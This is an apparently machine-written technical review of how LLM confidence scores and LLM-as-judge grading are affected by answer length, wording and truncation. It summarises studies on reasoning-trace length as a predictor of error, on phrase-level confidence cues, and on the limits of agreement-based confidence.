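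Judges do show length preferences when they compare longer texts. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a neutral judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of decided pairs, even though the summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. The longer summaries may have been better, so this is weaker evidence of bias than Soumik's padded pairs.

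Both experiments were about which text was better, a judgement that depends more on taste than checking an answer against a reference does. *One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to grading correctness. It tests whether reward models, networks trained to score answers as people would, choose a correct GSM8K solution over an incorrect one. When the correct solution was a verbose rewrite instead of the concise original, the accuracy of one Llama-based model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Accuracy also fell for three other models, but it rose from 49.5% to 83.7% for an older one, DeBERTa. A judge may therefore favour either long or short answers, so developers have to measure which kind their own judge favours.

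A judge's instructions can also introduce a length preference. Under the judge prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an answer passes if any part of it matches the reference, even if the answer is verbose. This keeps correct long answers from being marked wrong, but it also gives rambling answers more chances to pass. Two human raters agreed well with the judge (kappas of 0.81 and 0.73), but they applied the same rule, so their agreement can't show whether the rule favours length.

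Rubrics, which award points for each item an answer covers, have a similar effect. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses a correction for the medical benchmark HealthBench Hard that deducts 7.84 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters, so they lose about 16 points, some of which they may have earned through their content. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates a similar rise in score with length by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers, but cautions that asking for a different length also changes the content.

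A grader that agrees closely with people can also distort the evaluation of confidence scores. Ilia and Aziz collected human marks for 100 answers from each of four models on each of three question sets, and found that graders of similar accuracy could rank seven confidence scores quite differently. AUROC fell most for the best scores. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human marks and on average 0.11 less with the more accurate graders. The formula for random errors predicts part of this pattern, because under it the AUROCs furthest from 0.5 change most. It doesn't predict changes in rank, though with 100 answers some of those may be chance. Ilia and Aziz recommend comparing the AUROC of each score being tested under the grader with its AUROC under human marks.

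Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing AUROC separately for several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. This reduces the effect of any one judge's biases, but a length bias that all the judges share would remain.

### Exact matching and unfinished answers

On multiple-choice questions or GSM8K, a program can compare only the final letter or number with the key, so padding can't change the grade. If a confidence score still predicts correctness through length on such a task, the relation between length and error is real and doesn't come from a grader's preference for certain lengths.

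Exact matching only works this way if each answer has one standard form. On free text it is stricter than ROUGE-L, because one extra word can make a correct answer fail. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct open-ended answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. It rejected correct answers because they were paraphrased or because the reference answers were faulty or incomplete. Each of these rejections favours whichever method gave the answer less confidence, on Brier scores as well as AUROC. Methods chosen using exact-match grades appeared to beat the model's stated confidence by 0.239 Brier points, but were 0.103 points worse under human grades. On 144 new answers the disadvantage shrank to 0.017, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

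Length can still affect exact matching if the model runs out of tokens before it gives an answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro hit an 8,000-token limit on three of six trial calls. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent wrote more than 20,000 tokens on some calls and still finished, because its reasoning did not count towards the limit.

Papers differ in how they handle answers that are cut off or can't be parsed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) cuts responses at 4,096 tokens during training and penalises those that a program can't parse. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) excludes answers that hit a length limit but counts other parsing failures as wrong. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends unparseable multiple-choice answers to a model judge and excludes any that remain unclear.

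Counting unfinished traces as wrong, rather than excluding them, can change the AUROC substantially. Suppose 900 of 1,000 traces finish, 600 of them correctly, and the other 100 hit the length limit and count as wrong. A score that does not separate correct from incorrect answers among the finished traces, but gives the unfinished ones the lowest confidence, has an AUROC of 0.625. Excluding the unfinished traces lowers it to 0.5.

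If the deployed system has the same length limit, an unfinished answer is a real failure for the user, and a confidence score should get credit for predicting it. That credit is an artefact if the limit exists only to save money during testing. Unfinished traces probably come from harder problems, so excluding them would make the test easier. Excluding them also may not remove the link between length and error, since *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds that wrong answers tend to be longer even well below the limit.

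## Wording that raises or lowers confidence

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these grading problems, because a program only has to compare letters. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study which words in a reasoning trace are associated with high confidence in the final answer. Almost half of its 21,500 questions come from HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a short description. The rest come from four other datasets: MathQA (word problems), the science and mathematics parts of the exam benchmark MMLU, and two reading comprehension sets, RACE and CosmosQA. The main results cover seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

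### How the phrase regression works

The model first writes its reasoning. The researchers then add the words "So, the answer is" and read the probability of each option letter as the next token. The confidence score is the chosen option's share of the total for all the options:

confidence = P(chosen option) / Σ P(each option)

If "B" has a probability of 0.60, the other three letters have a combined 0.20, and unrelated tokens have the remaining 0.20, then the confidence in B is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75.

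Next, the researchers count how often each phrase of one to five words occurs in each trace. They divide a trace's counts by the square root of the sum of the squared counts, so that long traces don't get larger values. For example, if "answer" and "perhaps" were the only phrases counted, a trace with "answer" four times and "perhaps" three times would get the values 0.8 and 0.6, and so would a trace with "answer" eight times and "perhaps" six times. Without this step, the phrase counts could simply measure length, which *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* argues is a problem with counts of hedging words.

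A Lasso regression then predicts confidence from these values. With D traces, confidence yᵢ and phrase values fᵢ for trace i, it chooses the weights β that minimise

(1 / 2D) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ·β)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The second term penalises every non-zero weight, so phrases that add little to the prediction tend to get a weight of exactly zero. A positive weight means the phrase is associated with higher confidence. Ozaki and colleagues fit a separate regression for each phrase length and standardise the weights to compare them.

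### Which phrases go with high confidence

Ozaki and colleagues report that expressions such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "option hmm let try" are associated with higher confidence, while checking phrases such as "let check" and "make sure didn't" are associated with lower confidence. This is surprising, because a person who says "maybe" usually sounds unsure. The individual weights do not fit this pattern consistently. Below are some of the weights for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The printed phrases leave out common words, so "answer wait let" probably stands for something like "the answer. Wait, let me".

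| Phrase | Weight | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| options hmm | +2.08 | 1,107 |
| answer wait let | +1.54 | 505 |
| option perhaps answer | +1.48 | 371 |
| perhaps | −3.89 | 91,550 |
| subtract | −3.39 | 2,359 |
| really stuck | −8.76 | 865 |
| km upstream km | −5.52 | 44 |
| scored points total | −5.64 | 2 |

"Perhaps" by itself goes with lower confidence both here and in a newer DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. It goes with higher confidence only in combinations such as "option perhaps answer", which a model may write just before naming its choice. Checking phrases are also inconsistent, since "let verify" has a weight of +1.80 in the newer model.

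Some weights probably reflect the subject of the question. "Subtract" and "km upstream km" come from word problems, and the regression pools five datasets, so the weight of a word that is common in one dataset can reflect that dataset's typical confidence. Other weights depend on very few traces. For example, "scored points total" occurs only twice. In other models, many of the strongest positive phrases announce a decision, such as "final decision select". In GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, they include fragments of the markers that precede its final answer. A trace that has already named an option will make that option's letter very probable, whatever words introduce it.

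Ozaki and colleagues ran a second regression to predict whether the answer was correct. Most of the phrases strongly related to confidence had a weight of zero in this regression, and they conclude that wording can change confidence without reflecting accuracy. For the seven-billion-parameter model, however, the second regression had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at four of the five phrase lengths. It predicted correctness no better than chance at those lengths, so its zero weights are weak evidence that these particular phrases are unrelated to correctness.

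### Suppressing and injecting the phrases

To test whether the phrases cause high confidence, Ozaki and colleagues took the five phrases with the largest positive weights for each model and had the model answer the questions again. They prompted it to avoid those phrases in the suppression test and to use them in the injection test. The table includes two Llama models that the researchers report separately as failures.

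| Model | ECE before | ECE, suppressed | ECE, injected | Accuracy before | Accuracy, suppressed | Accuracy, injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 62.7% | 63.0% | 61.6% |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 75.9% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51.0% | 55.3% | 49.6% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 79.5% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78.3% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
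| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 27.4% | 50.1% | 29.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66.0% | 65.4% | 24.5% |
| R1 Llama | 0.245 | 0.079 | 0.267 | 62.0% | 25.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.121 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 38.2% | 28.2% | 24.0% |

Suppressing the phrases lowered ECE in six of the seven main models, which Ozaki and colleagues take as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence. But injecting them, which should have raised ECE, also lowered it in five of the seven.

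Changes in accuracy explain part of this. An overconfident model's ECE falls when its accuracy rises, even if its confidence stays the same. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, suppression raised average confidence from 0.96 to 0.99 for R1 Qwen3 and from 0.60 to 0.71 for Qwen2.5, but their calibration improved because accuracy rose even more. R1 Llama's ECE fell by two-thirds, but its accuracy dropped to the level of random guessing among four options.

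Phi-4 mini provides the clearest evidence for a causal effect. Suppression left its accuracy almost unchanged but lowered its average confidence from about 0.94 to 0.78. Yet injection lowered its average confidence even further, to at most 0.38. This upper limit is inferred from its accuracy and ECE, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE.

The accuracy figures also have problems. Nemotron's accuracy fell on four of the five datasets under suppression, but its reported average rose. Weighting the datasets by size gives a fall from about 53% to 48%. The two averages may cover different mixtures of questions, perhaps because some answers could not be parsed, and that would also affect the ECE.

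The suppression prompt bans words and also tells the model that its answers tend to be overconfident. When Ozaki and colleagues repeated the test without that remark, Nemotron's ECE fell by 0.011 instead of 0.081, and Qwen2.5's by 0.042 instead of 0.124. Most of the improvement in these two models therefore depended on the remark.

Other checks also support the causal claim. Banning random phrases worsened the ECE of all seven models and cut accuracy by 2 to 47 percentage points, so the choice of phrases matters. Suppressing the chosen phrases caused almost no change in the quality of reasoning steps, as graded by a separate model. The researchers also lowered the logits of the chosen phrases without any instruction in the prompt. A moderate penalty reduced the ECE of several models and mostly preserved accuracy, while a complete ban often harmed accuracy.

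Better calibration did not always mean better ranking. Ozaki and colleagues took the phrases from three datasets and suppressed them on MathQA and MMLU, and the ECE fell for all five models tested. Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 mini had the largest reductions, 0.103 and 0.131, but their AUROC also fell, by 0.157 and 0.176. Their average confidence was closer to their accuracy, but their confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

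### Why trace length has little effect on this score

Suppression also made the traces considerably shorter, so Ozaki and colleagues checked whether length could explain the changes in confidence. They estimated how much confidence changes with the logarithm of trace length. Most estimates were close to zero, and their signs differed between models. When they divided the traces into ten groups by length, average confidence was nearly the same in every group.

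Traces of similar length had nearly the same average confidence with the phrases suppressed, injected or left alone. This supports the conclusion about length but weakens the claim that the phrases control confidence.

The absence of a length effect on the option score is consistent with the strong effects on averages over a whole trace. Filler raises such an average because every added token counts towards it. The option score is a ratio of probabilities at one position after the trace, so it doesn't include the probabilities of the filler tokens. Filler can change the score only by changing the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

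Length and wording can also raise the option score only slightly, because it was already near its maximum. By the same calculation as before, average confidence was about 0.96 for R1 Qwen and 0.99 for Phi-4 before any intervention.

Longer reasoning can still affect confidence in the final answer through its content. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, finds that questions with longer reasoning traces tend to get lower confidence, probably because those questions are harder. Within a single trace, however, the probability of the final answer rises as the reasoning proceeds, at almost the same rate whether the answer is right or wrong. An analysis that compares only finished traces could miss this rise.

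### Rewording and stated confidence

Verbalised confidence doesn't seem to be an indirect report of the answer's token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), altering a model's internal activity just before the answer, where it produces the first token, did not change the confidence it later stated. Padding therefore can't raise stated confidence arithmetically, as it can raise an average of token probabilities. But wording can still affect stated confidence, because the model reads the answer before rating it.

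In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence scores on eleven models and four sets of factual questions, and measured three properties. Robustness is how little a score changes when the instructions are reworded, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". It is one minus the average standard deviation of the score across ten such prompts, using only prompts that lead to equivalent answers. Stability is the same calculation for equivalent answers sampled with one prompt. Sensitivity is how much more the score differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The results here are averages across models for PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

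| Score | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

Verbalised confidence looks best on robustness and stability, but largely because it hardly changes. A score that is always 0.9 would be perfectly robust and stable but have zero sensitivity. Xia and colleagues also simulated a score that depends only on the difficulty of the question. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, so good results on the usual measures don't show that a score responds to what the answer says.

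A second experiment found a much larger effect of wording. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave short answers to five open models with seven to nine billion parameters and asked only for the probability that each answer was correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the main reference form 0.114 more confidence on average than the first listed alternative. The gap was 0.152 where the two forms differed and −0.002 where they were identical. Across models, the gap ranged from 0.030 for Llama 3 8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5 9B.

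Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. Across all four datasets, a correct answer in its main form got only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. On TriviaQA, when Kim and Kang supplied the alternative form of the correct answer, the wrong answer got 0.019 more confidence than the correct one.

Familiarity may explain the preference. The main form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative. Familiarity may also explain why Xia and colleagues found such high stability. They sampled their equivalent answers from the model being tested, using prompts that asked for only the answer, so many were probably worded almost identically. Kim and Kang's alternatives came from the dataset and were often forms the model would not have produced. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) similarly reports that the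 internal components behind inflated stated confidence respond to the answer the model has committed to, but hardly to whether it is correct.

Scores based on token probabilities can depend even more on the surrounding words. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a short guess and a confidence rating. The ranking improved too, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of this improvement came from the instruction to give a short guess, and the request for a confidence rating added little. A threshold that works with one prompt may therefore fail with another, even when the answer is the same.

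### Does a longer answer get a higher stated confidence?

There is little evidence on this question. None of these experiments compares a model's stated confidence in an answer with its stated confidence in a padded version that has the same content. Kim and Kang used short answers and did not test the effect of adding words.

Studies that relate length to stated confidence have mixed results. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) trained models to state their confidence and found that outputs were longer when confidence was low, on both competition mathematics and school science questions. Difficult questions can produce both long outputs and low confidence, so this doesn't show that length lowers confidence.

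*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) predicts the opposite on theoretical grounds. It assumes that a model settles on an answer at the start, that later reasoning tends to agree with it, and that stated confidence grows with the share of the text that agrees. More reasoning would then raise confidence without making the answer more likely to be right, but only if that share grows as the text gets longer. If 80% of the tokens support the initial answer throughout, doubling the number of tokens leaves the share at 80%. The argument also excludes cases where the model finds a mistake and changes its answer.

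Tran (2026) found in *Not One Belief* that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the user sent more messages, even when accuracy did not change. Tran attributes the fall to the number of turns rather than new evidence, and found it mostly in that model. An effect of longer conversations is weak evidence about the effect of longer answers. On the same turns, the length-normalised likelihood of the answer often rose as stated confidence fell.

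*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that the same reasoning trace can get a different stated confidence depending on the text around it. The effect was hard to measure because the model, when asked for a number from 0 to 99, usually chose 98 or 99. The researchers therefore compared how often it chose 99. An experiment on padding would have the same problem, because an increase from 98 to 99 shows little about how much the padding matters.

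In the closest controlled experiments, models judge text instead of stating confidence in their own answers. Soumik found that some judges prefer padded answers and others do not. In a companion test, Soumik shortened answers by removing real content, and all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. A test of stated confidence would therefore need to separate padding from useful detail. The verbose solutions in *One Bias After Another* don't fully separate the two, because the prompt for them called for more explanation and context while keeping the final answer.

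Longer explanations raise the confidence of human readers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were correct. The explanations had median lengths of 115, 34 and 9 words for GPT-3.5, and began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People were more confident after reading long explanations than short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty. The long explanations also contained more reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether padding alone raises confidence. The statements of certainty also strongly affected people's estimates, and matching them to the model's internal confidence made those estimates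 better calibrated and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

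## Reasoning length as a predictor of error

Human readers were more confident after reading long explanations, but a model is more often wrong when its reasoning trace is long. On all four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. Correcting confidence scores for length could therefore discard useful evidence.

### Trace length after reasoning training

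*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) uses length itself as the confidence score, with shorter traces counting as more confident. It compares six reasoning models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with ordinary Qwen2.5 models that had no reasoning training. Each model answered about 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, most of them multiple-choice sets on medicine, science and general knowledge. Under three different prompts, the models also gave their confidence as a phrase, as a number from 0 to 100, or as a number for each of their five best guesses. Another Qwen model graded the answers.

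The table shows the AUROC of each score, averaged over datasets and prompts. For the last column, Devic and colleagues rescaled trace length and stated confidence to the same mean and spread, then added them.

| Model | Trace length | Stated confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (no reasoning training) | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT 32B | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 32B | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
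| Skywork-OR1 32B | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (no reasoning training) | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.622 |
| Nemotron 7B | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.695 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 0.622 | 0.607 | 0.649 |

After reasoning training, reasoning length predicts errors about as well as stated confidence does. Their sum predicted errors better than either alone in 110 of 120 tests on the larger reasoning models. One reason may be that stated confidence is coarse. When asked for a number, Skywork-OR1 gave only multiples of five, mostly above 60. Length also works when the prompt doesn't ask for confidence. Asking only for an answer changed length's average AUROC by no more than 0.005 for the three 32B models tested.

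Devic and colleagues capped responses at 4,096 tokens. Reasoning models are much more likely than ordinary models to reach that limit, so unfinished traces may explain part of the gap between the two.

Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training fundamentally changes how length relates to accuracy. One possible cause they tested was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that divides each answer's reward or penalty by its length, so it penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. They trained a 7B model with and without this division. Length's average AUROC rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with the division and 0.591 without it, so the division is not necessary for the effect, although both gains are small.

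One proposed explanation for why reasoning length predicts error is that an uncertain model branches more often, and the branches make the trace longer. The text could branch at forking tokens, which are high-entropy words such as "maybe" and "wait". In the reasoning models, the median correlation between the number of these tokens in a trace and its length was well above 0.8. For OpenThinker2, counting occurrences of the 50 tokens with the highest entropy gave an AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length on the same answers.

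### Length without reasoning training

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi disputes that length is informative because of reasoning training. The study tests eight configurations of open-weight models: two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each run with its reasoning mode on and off; two Olmo-3 reasoning models; and two Gemma-3 models, which have had no reasoning training. Each configuration answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers. The problems come from three competition mathematics benchmarks with open-ended answers (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, with ten). A program graded every answer by exact match.

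On MATH-500, reasoning length predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 for all eight models. The average was 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others, and Gemma-3 27B had the highest value. This shows that length can be a strong signal without reasoning training, but switching reasoning on did raise the AUROC by 0.030 for the smaller Qwen3 model and 0.011 for the larger one.

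Althoubi summarises Devic and colleagues' results as 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models. The 0.79 matches their best average for length combined with stated confidence, but the highest model average for length alone is 0.75.

The proposed explanation for the conflicting results is a difference in answer format. Across models and benchmarks, length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. A model without reasoning training writes a similar amount for most multiple-choice or factual questions, so length does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. However, its solutions to competition problems range from a few lines to several pages.

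Devic and colleagues' data fit this account. On TriviaQA, the ordinary 32B Qwen2.5 model wrote an average of 755 characters when it was right and 886 when it was wrong. Skywork-OR1 averaged 2,666 characters when right and 4,601 when wrong, even after traces longer than 10,000 characters were excluded. Reasoning training may therefore make length a useful predictor of error on short questions by making lengths vary more, while on hard mathematics they already vary widely for any model.

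*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) found a similar range for trace length on multiple-choice questions, with AUROCs from 0.524 to 0.827 and a mean of 0.696 across seven models and three benchmarks.

Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because all of Althoubi's open-ended questions are mathematics and most of the multiple-choice ones are not. Devic and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 for OpenThinker2 on TriviaQA, which has free-text trivia questions, and almost the same values, 0.81 to 0.83, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU.

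Unfinished traces also affect the mathematics results, despite a limit of 32,768 tokens. With reasoning on, 7.8% of the smaller Qwen3 model's AIME answers could not be read, presumably because most of those traces ran out of tokens. These unreadable answers make up 28% of the model's errors on AIME. The corresponding share on MATH-500 is about 11%, so the results there are more reliable.

### The guessing ceiling

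Multiple choice also limits how high the AUROC of any confidence score can go, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

A perfect score would rank every known answer above every wrong one. But nothing in the model's output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so a lucky guess ranks above a wrong answer only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

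ceiling = K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

where the first term is the share of correct answers that the model knew, and the second is half the share that it guessed.

Gemma-3 12B was right on 38.6% of its usable answers on GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing gets 25%. By the formula, 18.1% of its usable answers were correct without guessing, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The AUROC ceiling is therefore 0.470 + 0.265, or 0.735. Agreement across the model's eight samples had an AUROC of 0.605, which is 21% of the way from chance (0.5) to a perfect score of 1, but 45% of the way to the ceiling.

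On MMLU-Pro, the ceiling was at least 0.98 for every model, because ten options make lucky guesses rare and the models were fairly accurate. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain why length never scored above 0.798 there.

The ceiling assumes that a model that does not know the answer is equally likely to pick any option. If a model reliably picks the same wrong option on some questions, a score that detects those questions could exceed the ceiling. The same study finds that wrong answers do tend to coincide, especially with reasoning on, but agreement still stayed below the ceiling in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

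### Hard questions and bad attempts

A long trace may mean that the question is hard or that the attempt went badly. Devic and colleagues tried to separate the two with 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted into difficulty levels. Length still predicted errors better than chance among problems of the same level, but problems within a level can differ a good deal in difficulty.

A stricter test compares several attempts at the same question. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times and left out attempts that didn't finish. On competition mathematics, Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model was right 63.4% of the time on its shortest attempt at each question, 47.7% on a random attempt and 28.9% on the longest. For DeepSeek's R1 the figures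 were 83.3%, 78.2% and 58.9%. Each comparison uses the same questions, so their difficulty can't explain the difference. Harder questions still needed longer reasoning overall.

The extra length may come from failed attempts within the trace. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also finds that among traces for the same question, shorter ones are more accurate, especially for harder questions. Deleting the failed branches from incorrect traces raised accuracy substantially, which suggests that these branches lengthen a trace and cause errors in the reasoning that follows.

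*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length matters mainly for questions a model gets right only some of the time. On those questions, accuracy is highest for attempts near or slightly below the average length of the correct ones, and lower for attempts that are shorter or longer than that.

The link between length and error also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's MATH-500 traces into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups to 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was still 84.4% in its longest group, a few points below its peak. A length correction with one slope for both models would penalise Qwen3's long traces too much or R1's too little.

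### Hedging words as a measure of length

Althoubi counted hedges such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in the smaller Qwen3 model's MATH-500 answers. Residualising this count on length cut its AUROC from 0.807 to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. The number of hedges beyond what is typical for a trace's length therefore did not help predict whether the answer was right.

The forking-token results may also reflect response length. One of Devic and colleagues' word lists included "however" and "or", which appear in almost any long text. When OpenThinker2 was asked to state its confidence as a phrase, counting the six words on that list gave an average AUROC of 0.734, close to the 0.743 for length.

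But residualising can't show whether uncertainty or length comes first. If uncertainty leads a model to branch and the branches make the trace longer, subtracting the effect of length also subtracts the effect of uncertainty. The result shows only that a hedge count adds little once the length is known.

Residualising can also mislead when a word is rare. For Gemma-3 12B, it lowered the AUROC of the hedge count from 0.467 to 0.148, much worse than chance. If many traces contain no hedges, their raw scores are tied, and subtracting a length trend ranks them by length in the wrong order. A score that ranked purely by length in the wrong order would have an AUROC of 0.107 for this model, so the 0.148 is probably weak evidence about hedging.

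Other evidence suggests that hedging sometimes helps predict errors beyond what length alone predicts. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) finds that, after controlling for length, wrong attempts contain more hedges per thousand characters on one of two sets of tasks, but it finds no clear difference on the other.

Pandey and colleagues divide the number of hedges in a reasoning trace by the number of checking phrases plus one. A trace with six hedges and two phrases such as "let me check" scores 6/3, or 2. Higher scores mean more doubt. This ratio had a mean AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.696 for length, and traces with no hedges were right 96.1% of the time. Length may still contribute to both results. Doubling the length of the example trace with the same mix of phrases would raise its score from 2 to 12/5, or 2.4, and a short trace has fewer chances to contain a hedge.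 Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt that discourages hedging, or encourages empty checking phrases, could distort the score.

### Length on a new benchmark

Reasoning length predicted errors less well outside MATH-500 for all eight models in Althoubi's study, with an AUROC 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks combined. Of the four signals compared, length had the largest drop for six models and was within 0.003 of the largest for the other two. The log-probability of the output did better on the other benchmarks than on MATH-500 for six of the eight models.

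Two of those four benchmarks are multiple choice, which accounts for some of the drop. Pooling benchmarks also makes length less predictive of error, because a normal length on one benchmark is long on another. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model wrote about 16,100 tokens per problem on AIME and 9,500 on GPQA-Diamond, but was right more often on AIME (72% compared with 63%). Treating longer answers as less reliable would therefore rank many correct AIME answers below wrong GPQA ones. A developer whose users ask many kinds of questions would have the same problem.

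Reasoning length may also stop tracking difficulty on unfamiliar problems. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) trained small models from scratch on the written steps of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. The length of a model's trace roughly followed the problem's difficulty when the problem resembled the training data, but not when it had a different structure.

### A prediction that wording can change

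Length can predict errors across many traces even if making one trace longer has no effect on its answer. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) measures the correlation and the effect of wordiness separately. In ordinary samples from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. Among traces that followed the same plan but spelled it out at different lengths, the relation almost vanished for most models, with a pooled accuracy difference of −0.005 on MATH-500. A group of DeepSeek models did slightly better with the longer version. The negative correlation therefore came mainly from what the long traces contained, such as harder or less successful attempts, rather than from their wordiness.

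Length is an unreliable confidence score because it can change without any change in accuracy. Suppose a system sends every trace of more than 5,000 tokens to a human checker because such traces have often been wrong. Its developer then tells the model to write out each calculation in full, and all traces grow by half. A 4,000-token trace becomes 6,000 tokens and goes to the checker, although its answer is no less likely to be right. The threshold no longer works, even though the traces are still ranked in the same order.

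A confidence score based only on trace length can still have a high AUROC, so a good AUROC on ordinary traces doesn't show that a score is unaffected by padding. *U-Space* tests the effect of padding directly by inserting uninformative reasoning text while keeping the question and final answer fixed, so any systematic change in a score must come from the insertion. The uncertainty estimates it examined were sensitive to the added length.

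Measuring length takes no extra computation, so a more elaborate confidence score is worth using only if it provides information about errors that length doesn't. Althoubi recommends reporting results for length alone alongside those for any new score. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) makes this comparison for scores based on the least confident stretch of a trace, using only attempts at the same problem so that differences in difficulty can't favor either measure.

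## Confident errors and why agreement misses them

A confident error is a wrong answer with a high confidence score. Padding can cause such errors by inflating an averaged confidence score, but many would remain even if every answer had the same length. A model can reason fluently to a wrong answer, and then both the probability of that answer and the agreement between repeated attempts can be as high as for a right one.

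### What the final token's probability measures

Suppose a model makes an arithmetic slip in the third line of a word problem and ends with "so the total is 42. The answer is". The next token will almost certainly be 42, because the text has already stated it. If the arithmetic had been right and the total were 45, then 45 would have been just as probable. The probability of the final token depends on the trace r before it, while the model's overall chance of giving an answer is an average over all the traces it might have written:

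P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

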